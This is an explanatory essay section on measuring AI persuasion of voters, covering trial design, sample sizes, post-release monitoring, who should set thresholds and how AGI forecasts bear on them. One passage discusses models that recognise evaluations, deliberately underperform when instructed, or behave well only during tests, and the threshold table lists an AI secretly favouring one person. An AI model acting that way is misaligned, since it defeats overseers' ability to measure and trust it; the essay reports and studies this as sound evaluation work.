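The studies have limits as a test for elections. Their measure of efficacy includes honest persuasion as well as manipulation, and a conversation may have more effect than a set of cards simply because it is more engaging. Akbulut and colleagues studied only text conversations between one person and one model, not manipulation of whole groups. King cautions that behaviour in the laboratory may not predict behaviour outside it.

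### Can AI models stand in for voters?

Testing persuasion on thousands of people is expensive, and some tests would be unethical to run on them. Many researchers therefore have the tested model try to persuade another AI model. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, adapted nine published automated tests and ran them on the same 15 models. The tasks ranged from making an argument more persuasive to persuading a simulated person to give away money.

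If the tests measured one general ability, they would rank the models in a similar order. But the average correlation between rankings was only 0.25 among the eight tests that gave consistent results (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Seven models came first on at least one of the nine tests. Among the five most advanced models, the kind safety rules mainly target, the average correlation was zero.

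Refusals explain part of the disagreement. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five tests of honest persuasion, but among the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation. It refused every game in which it had to trick another model into saying a secret word. In a test that asked models to argue for a false claim, GPT-5.6 Sol instead corrected the claim 64 percent of the time. When it argued as asked, it succeeded 91 percent of the time, compared with a median of 63 percent across the models.

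A model may therefore score low for manipulation because it refuses to manipulate people, even if it is able to. This matters if someone later removes its safeguards. Dementaviciute and colleagues advise regulators to ask which tasks a developer used, what it told the model to do and how it scored refusals.

Simulated people also behave differently from real ones. When Akbulut and colleagues repeated their conversations with simulated participants, Gemini used manipulative techniques more often than it had with humans. Simulated societies add another uncertainty, because the designer has to decide how opinions spread between simulated citizens.

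### What each method can rule in or out

| Method | What it can show | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' impressions | Which text people find convincing | That the less impressive text changes more minds |
| Randomised trials | A model's average effect on particular people in a particular setting | Effects elsewhere, or too small for the sample |
| Expert contests | That a model beats particular skilled people under the same rules | That other experts, or the same ones in person, would do better |
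| Simulated people and societies | Warning signs, including in tests too dangerous for volunteers | That real people would respond differently |
| Agent tasks | That a model can carry out an operation from start to finish | That it would succeed with better software |
| Monitoring after release | That people are misusing a system, and how | Misuse of private copies, or misuse that nobody has detected |

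In an agent task, testers give the model a goal and software tools, such as a closed copy of a social network in which to run 50 false accounts. A success is strong evidence that the model can do the task, but a failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because results can depend on the tools. In a biology test in OpenAI's o1 system card, the smaller o1-mini model ordered DNA online in all ten attempts with one company's browser software and in none without it. The same software lowered o1's success rate at looking up a virus's genetic sequence from 83 to 17 percent. OpenAI's later framework accordingly treats the result of a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what users might achieve.

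The results of contests between AI and human experts depend heavily on the rules. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the confidence interval for AI's lead over professional canvassers runs from 4.3 to 7.5 points. That is precise enough to establish a lead, but only in text conversations with paid participants.

Evaluators can reasonably start with automated tests and agent tasks, which are cheap enough to repeat for every version of a model, and run a human trial when the results change markedly. The automated tests should cover several tasks, because a model that looks harmless on one may be among the most capable on another.

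### The cost of precision

A trial's size limits what it can rule out. The number of people needed in each of two groups is roughly

*n* ≈ 16*σ*²/*δ*²,

where *σ* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary, and *δ* is the smallest difference the researchers want to detect. The 16 gives them about an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size, at the usual 5 percent level of statistical significance.

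If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a 1-point difference requires 16 × 25² ÷ 1² = 10,000 people per group. Detecting a 3-point difference requires about 1,100. Halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed.

In the mayoral example, suppose the model is exactly as persuasive as the canvassers. With 1,100 people per group, the test has about an 80 percent chance of showing that the model's advantage over them is below the 3-point threshold. If the model's true advantage is 2 points, the test needs 10,000 people per group to have the same chance. Developers whose models are close to a threshold therefore need the largest tests.

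A trial needs fewer participants if researchers ask for their views beforehand. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier ones reduces the number needed from 10,000 to about 3,600. Dividing participants into more groups increases the number needed. The Google DeepMind studies had about 370 people per group in each country and subject. Under the assumptions above, that is enough to detect differences of about 5 points, or about 3 with the countries combined. These estimates are rough because the studies mostly analysed yes-or-no outcomes.

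A large company could run studies of this size. At the $2.39 per person calculated earlier for recruitment and computing on Prolific, 20,000 participants would cost about $48,000. Canvassers would be harder to arrange, since 10,000 conversations of 15 minutes each would take 2,500 hours. Campaigns already run many experiments. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 of them, covering 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents.

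Votes are harder to study than opinions on a scale. When about half of people choose each option, *σ* is 50 points, so detecting a 1-point change takes 40,000 people per group. If only one in ten people invited to talk to the chatbot does so, a 5-point effect on those who talk becomes a half-point effect across everyone invited, which takes 160,000 people per group to detect.

### Models that change, and models that recognise tests

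A test result applies to the version of the model that researchers tested. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* reports that the company ran two human persuasion tests on a near-final version, trained the model a little further, and judged that the results still held. That may well have been right for a small change. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger thezvi criticized a larger gap in the earlier card, arguing that most of its tests had used a weaker version of o1 than the one OpenAI released.

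Training for persuasion can matter more than a new model. Hackenburg and colleagues used it to raise the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9. Anyone who downloads such a model can do the same after its developer has finished testing, so a developer that plans to publish a model's weights should also test a copy trained to persuade.

Conclusions about a whole technology also go out of date. In May 2025, chatbots appeared no more persuasive than campaign advertisements, but by August, Chen and colleagues were testing models that were clearly more persuasive than the advertisements. A threshold therefore needs both a number and an expiry date for its test results. Google checks for major changes in ability after each round of later training, and may test more often if progress speeds up.

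A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's lowest tier for loss of control already covers models that can tell, when prompted, that they are being evaluated, and that may deliberately perform worse when instructed to. Higher tiers cover models that evade detection more reliably.

Measures of propensity are especially vulnerable to a model that behaves well only during tests, because it would seem safer than it is. Google DeepMind's trials used invented supplements and campaign groups. A participant who can't leave the browser window might believe these are real, but a knowledgeable model could notice that they don't exist. Testers can compare how often a model uses manipulative techniques in trials and in ordinary use. A large gap would be a reason to distrust the trial, although the two kinds of conversation will also differ for other reasons.

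### Trials in real elections and effects on whole populations

The most convincing test would be a trial in a real election, but a trial large enough to detect an effect could also change the result. If 40,000 people talked to a chatbot and 1 percent of them switched from one candidate to the other, the gap between the candidates would change by 800 votes. Telling participants about the experiment afterwards would not change the votes they had already cast.

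Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so they used small stakes and told participants the truth at the end. Google DeepMind is still working out how to test influence on deeply held personal beliefs ethically. For elections, researchers could more safely study neutral reminders to vote and check turnout in public records, or use fictional candidates. Neither method would show how easily a chatbot could turn people against a politician they have long supported.

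Some effects are too small to detect in individuals but large across a population. Suppose 20 million voters use the same assistant, and a slight slant leads 0.2 percent of them to switch candidates. The margin between the candidates changes by 80,000 votes, but an experiment would need a million people per group to detect a 0.2-point shift.

Other effects, such as the loss of trust in real recordings described earlier, occur only across groups of people. People in the control group also hear about the election from those who used the chatbot, which makes the groups more alike and hides part of the effect. Researchers can reduce this problem by assigning whole towns to each group, but they would need many towns, and the trial still couldn't measure a change that affected every town at once.

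### Is monitoring after release too late?

These difficulties are the best argument for OpenAI's preference for monitoring how people use a model. Monitoring covers real users, new versions and methods that no tester thought of. It can also show which harms actually occur, and so improve later tests.

The main objection is delay. Suppose investigators need 30 days on average to find an influence operation. If an operation started 90 days before the vote, they would typically stop it with 60 days left, but one that started 10 days before would probably finish before they found it.

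A developer also can't see some things that matter, such as whether anyone read the messages. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) finds promise in thresholds based on test results and observed effects, but notes that developers may lack information about those effects, especially for open models. It suggests that other ways of monitoring the market may be necessary.

Testing before release and monitoring afterward can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. A developer could avoid releasing a much more persuasive model in the two months before a major election, which would give monitors time to learn how people misuse it. Developers have to rely more on testing before release when anyone can download a model's weights.

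### Who should set the line?

Testing can estimate how many votes a model might change, but people must decide how many are too many. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that risk management normally sets criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before anyone analyses the risks. It finds that new safety practices for advanced AI often fit poorly with established risk management methods and may even undermine them. A capability threshold can hide a decision about how much harm to accept, because "the model can do this" sounds like a purely technical finding.

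Companies have made most of these decisions so far. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of zero for how it decided what level of risk to tolerate, because it found no evidence that the developer had consulted the public or regulators. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that industry should not make the choice alone. It cites a survey in which 51 to 78 percent of AI experts agreed that third parties should set such thresholds.

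A government that sets the limit for political persuasion also competes in elections, and could choose a limit that hampers the opposition's campaign tools while exempting official information services. An independent electoral commission, where one exists, would be a better third party to set it. AI experts can advise the commission on what a test can detect, but they have no special claim to decide how much interference voters should tolerate.

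Several bodies can share the work of setting and testing a threshold. A legislature could set the principle, for example that no AI system should be able to reverse a typical close election undetected. The commission could express this as a specific number of votes and ask a citizens' assembly whether that margin was acceptable. Technical specialists would then design the trial, and auditors independent of the developer would run it or check the raw results. The commission should fix the decision rule before seeing any results.

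## Which judgements depend on forecasts of general intelligence?

An electoral commission can decide how much AI interference is too much without knowing when, or whether, artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is a contested term that roughly means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Other decisions depend more on forecasts of its arrival. A government has reason to redesign its taxes now if it expects AI to do most paid work by 2030, but can wait if it expects this in 2080.

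### Conditional claims and forecasts

A conditional claim has the form "a system that can do X in setting Y raises risk Z". A forecast says that such systems will exist by a given year. "A chatbot that can befriend undecided voters for months makes covert influence easier" is a conditional claim, and it can be true even if nobody ever builds the chatbot. Estimating the harm by a certain date takes both:

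chance of harm by 2030 = chance that the system exists by 2030 × chance of harm if it does.

Two people who agree about politics can still reach very different estimates of the total harm a system would add if they disagree about technology. For example, nonplus gives a 23 percent chance of extreme concentration of power, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and obeys its controllers. Someone who thinks that condition has a 40 percent chance of being met should put this part of the risk at about 9 percent, and someone who gives it 90 percent should put it at about 21 percent.

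A conditional forecast can also mislead people about causes. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of predicting the economy if the opposition wins an election. Forecasters might expect a weak economy after such a win only because a weak economy makes the win more likely. Similarly, they might expect less trust in elections if companies release more persuasive chatbots, when the cause of both is a government that has stopped enforcing its rules. A threshold needs a causal claim about what would happen if only the chatbots changed.

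AI can't yet be relied on for conditional forecasts. Alexander reports that the best AI forecasters now equal or beat top people on ordinary questions, but that they did significantly worse on conditional ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute is studying causal forecasts with the strategy game Freeciv. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens, which they can't do with an election.

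### Lazar and Cuéllar's fixed target

*AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* (Lazar and Cuéllar, 2025) shows how to analyse a future technology without predicting when it will arrive. The paper considers what would follow if companies built an AI agent that performs at a competent to expert level on a wide range of tasks. This agent would have substantial task autonomy, meaning that it could complete an assigned task without step-by-step direction. But it would have little role autonomy, which is the ability to fill a whole job, including choosing which tasks to do. For example, it could draft replies to 500 benefit appeals overnight, but it would not notice on its own that the appeal form confuses people and start redesigning it.

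Lazar and Cuéllar then examine the society that the agent would enter, including its inequality, the state of its public debate, the power of its large companies and any elected leaders who are dismantling checks on their power. They use this to identify particular hazards and benefits. The hazards include an AI companion that wins someone's trust and then steers their beliefs, and a bureaucracy that obeys every order. The benefits include an agent that might warn its user about attempts at manipulation, or represent a community group that lacks the staff to take part in a decision. In each case, they claim that some feature of the agent makes a certain harm or benefit more likely, but they decline to combine these claims into a prediction of the net result.

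Starting the analysis from society guards against the common mistake of inferring large effects from a technology's abilities alone. Lazar and Cuéllar point to early warnings that synthetic content would bring down democracies. They think such content has so far been more or less irrelevant compared with the other threats those democracies face.

The method also remains useful even though AI agents have improved a great deal since the essay appeared in September 2025, because a conditional claim still applies when its condition starts to come true.

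Choosing which AI systems to analyse still depends partly on a forecast. Lazar and Cuéllar set aside agents that can fill whole jobs and AI systems that outperform human researchers, so a reader who expects both within three years may think they have analysed a brief transitional stage. They also decline to predict the net result, so their method doesn't show which hazard is most likely, which a legislature needs to know if it has money to address only one.

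### Skill, breadth and autonomy

The description of the target draws on the "levels of AGI" that researchers at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, rate systems on performance, meaning how well they do a task compared with people:

- emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better
- competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult
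- expert: at least as good as the 90th percentile of skilled adults
- exceptional: at least as good as the 99th percentile
- superhuman: better than everyone

The comparison is with people who have the skill, so a system that writes in English competes only with fluent writers of English.

The other main scale that Morris and colleagues use is generality, or breadth. A narrow system does one task or a clearly defined set of tasks. A general system does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new ones, and is rated by the level it reaches on most of them. A model that wrote letters at the expert level but did most other things like an unskilled person would therefore be an "emerging AGI". They gave ChatGPT that rating in 2023, and rated image generators as expert but narrow.

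Autonomy has a separate scale, running from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. Greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but people decide how much to allow. A ministry could buy a model that can decide claims by itself and use it only to summarise files. Morris and colleagues associate targeted manipulation with AI as a consultant, mass job losses with AI as an expert, and concentration of power with full autonomy. Full autonomy may be too high a threshold for concentration of power. A ruler with a small, loyal staff to assign the work could concentrate power using agents that never choose their own tasks, so the line between task autonomy and role autonomy is more useful for government.

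Critics have found other weaknesses. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, replace the division into narrow and general with graded levels of generality. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that the percentile levels need further specification and that the choice of tests and any later revisions remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the levels. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks count and how many a system must pass. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on their levels, finds that existing tests don't cover the full range of human thinking and lack robust comparisons with people.

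An election authority can largely ignore forecasts of general intelligence, because it has to test one ability at a time. Percentiles are a bigger problem for floor thresholds, because a system that outperforms 90 percent of caseworkers on average may still fail most claimants with irregular earnings.

### What each threshold needs

The ratings below are rough judgements of the minimum a system would need to have an effect, and today's models may exceed that minimum. "Low" autonomy means a person starts each job and decides what to do with the result.

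| Threshold | Skill | Breadth | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading voters in conversation | Competent, if conversations are cheap | Narrow | Low |
| Fabricating images and recordings | Expert | Narrow | Low |
| Writing fake letters, comments and survey answers | Competent | Narrow | Low |
| Designing amendments and finding loopholes | Expert | Narrow | Low |
| Drafting bills and regulations | Expert, with very few errors | Narrow | Low |
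| Answering voters' practical questions | Expert, in every language offered | Narrow | Low |
| Mediating debates and summarising consultations | Competent, including for minority views | Narrow | Low |
| Watching a population | Emerging; a ruler can tolerate errors | Narrow | Low |
| Breaking into a voter roll | Competent to expert, depending on the defences | Narrow | Task |
| Deciding routine benefit claims | Expert, including in unusual cases | Narrow | Task |
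| Secretly favouring one person | Expert at avoiding detection | Narrow | Task |
| Running false accounts for months | Competent | Moderate | Task |
| Organising a ballot initiative | Competent | Moderate | Task |
| Acting as a citizen's delegate | Competent, on any subject that comes up | Moderate | Task |
| Keeping an agency running when staff refuse orders | Competent | Wide | Task with a loyal staff, role without one |
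| Making a state need its citizens less | Expert | Very wide, including physical work | Role |

A narrow system could cross eleven of the sixteen thresholds, including those for persuasion, fabricated media and routine administrative decisions. A law that took effect only when AI reached general intelligence would come too late for all eleven. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes a similar argument about national security, that policy should depend on specific dangerous abilities rather than an unspecified AGI threshold because abilities arrive unevenly. A system that can't fold clothes, for example, may still be a security concern. The paper singles out cyberattacks, virology and automated AI research. Of these, only cyberattacks bear directly on elections, so a government that adopted this approach would have to add most of the democratic thresholds itself.

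The last two rows depend more on forecasts of general intelligence, because replacing a state's workforce means doing many kinds of work, some of it physical. But a narrow system can sometimes be enough, for example when a government automates only the step at which officials approve payments.

### Does persuasion improve with general ability?

A narrow threshold could still depend on general progress if the skill it requires improves only as models get better at everything. The evidence on whether persuasion is such a skill is mixed.

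The UK trials of 2025 suggest that the link between a model's size and its persuasiveness is weak, since training for persuasion let a small model match a much larger one. Among models whose later training was done by their own developers, Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable relationship between the two. Grok 3 used an estimated 12 times as much computing as GPT-4o but moved opinion by 9.1 points, compared with 11.8 for the newer version of GPT-4o. If the trend across all the models continued, a model with 100 times the computing of the largest then available would move opinion by only 3.2 points more.

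Chen and colleagues reached a different conclusion in March 2026, attributing the larger effects they measured to "recent gains in general LLM capabilities". Their ranking of models fits this explanation poorly. Grok 4 had scored about twice as high as OpenAI's earlier o3 on a broad test of expert knowledge, but it was the least persuasive model in the second round and, on most measures, in the first.

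Older and newer models are hard to compare because in the second round, unlike the first, the chatbots always argued against a participant's existing view. Grok 4 took part in both rounds, and its effect on the immigration question fell from 18.8 points to 12.0. Measuring the other models against Grok 4 roughly corrects for the difference between rounds. In August 2025 the models from the other three companies beat it by about 1.6 points on average across the two issues, and in November their successors beat it by about 4.5. By this measure the newer models gained around 3 points, which supports Chen and colleagues, although the margin of error probably includes no gain. The successors may also have improved because of changes in training that had little to do with general ability.

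Both results can be right. In the later contest with human experts, the number of factual claims in a conversation correlated closely with how persuasive it was, and a model with broader knowledge has more claims to make. Even the small model in the UK trials had learned from a very wide range of text before it was trained to persuade. General progress probably makes persuasion somewhat easier. But a small model can persuade as well as a much larger one, so a forecast of AGI is a poor substitute for measuring persuasion directly.

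### Altman's prediction

In an October 2023 post, Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that superhuman persuasion would come "well before" superhuman general intelligence. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post. The forecast includes no dates.

The first half has come true for text conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues made 318 estimates of how persuasive individual humans were, counting coached debaters twice. The highest was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI average. They estimated a less than 0.1 percent chance that another person from any of the groups they tested would beat the AI. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group of persuaders. On the scale of Morris and colleagues, this is close to superhuman performance at a narrow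 task.

AI's advantage in persuasion came from its speed and volume. If "superhuman persuasion" means being able to talk almost anyone into almost anything, as it did in OpenAI's old "critical" level, AI has not achieved it. It is also still unclear whether superhuman persuasion will arrive well before superhuman general intelligence. AI remains well short of outperforming everyone at a wide range of tasks, but it has been improving quickly, and the gap between the two milestones could turn out to be a few years.

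Altman's concern seems to have changed since then. According to the summary of the *Conversations with Tyler* episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, recorded in October 2025, he worried more about accidental persuasion by AI than about an intentional takeover. Accidental persuasion requires only a model with a slight slant and a very large number of users, without any new capability.

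### The record of AI forecasts

The best argument for keeping forecasts is that institutions take years to change and AI has mostly moved faster than people expected. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with outcomes. In August 2025 Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94 percent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026. According to Alexander, as recently as that summer top forecasters had put the chance of this happening in 2026 at 5 percent.

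Some forecasts were accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. The largest miss, and the result most relevant to election offices, was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where forecasters expected 62 percent and models reached 82 percent. A few forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as quickly as in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid progress. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that OpenAI's 2025 revenue slightly exceeded the project's prediction, while the company's market value fell short.

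Forecasts of AI's effects on society have a different record from forecasts of its abilities. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large change in economic output or employment by now, and they were right. People who expected deepfakes to dominate the 2024 US election were too early. So AI's abilities have tended to arrive sooner than forecast, while at least some of their effects have come later. Even a correct forecast of what AI can do may therefore be a poor guide to when it will affect elections or public offices, as the argument about slow adoption implies.

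### Preparing without a date

Governments can reply to the problem of slow institutions by tying preparation to abilities that testers observe. The trigger has to come early enough to leave time for the work:

trigger level = dangerous level − (yearly progress × years of preparation).

Suppose an election authority considers a model dangerous if it can break into a copy of the voter registration system in 50 percent of attempts. Today's best model succeeds in 10 percent, the figure is rising by 10 points a year, and better defences would take three years to install. The authority should start installing them when the best model reaches 20 percent (50 − 10 × 3). If progress is really 20 points a year, the same calculation gives −10, so the authority should already have started.

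This approach needs an estimate of how fast one ability is improving, but no opinion about general intelligence. Given the record, that estimate should probably be higher than the recent trend. Todd notes that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20, so an authority that treats a score of 4 percent as negligible may lose most of its warning time.

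Passing a law is slow, so a legislature can shorten the preparation by doing it early. For example, it could pass a law now that requires phone companies to verify who is behind automated political calls once an independent test shows that most listeners can't recognise a cloned voice. If a test has already shown this, the duty would begin at once. Paper ballots, audits and a working appeals process make sense on any timetable because they protect people against ordinary mistakes and human fraud as well as AI.

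Observed triggers work least well for the broadest threshold in the table, because by the time the evidence is clear, citizens may have lost much of their power to make the state respond. People who think AI could do most paid work within ten years have a strong reason to decide now how citizens would keep their influence. Those who think it will take fifty years can reasonably put other problems first, and no test of present models will show which forecast is right.
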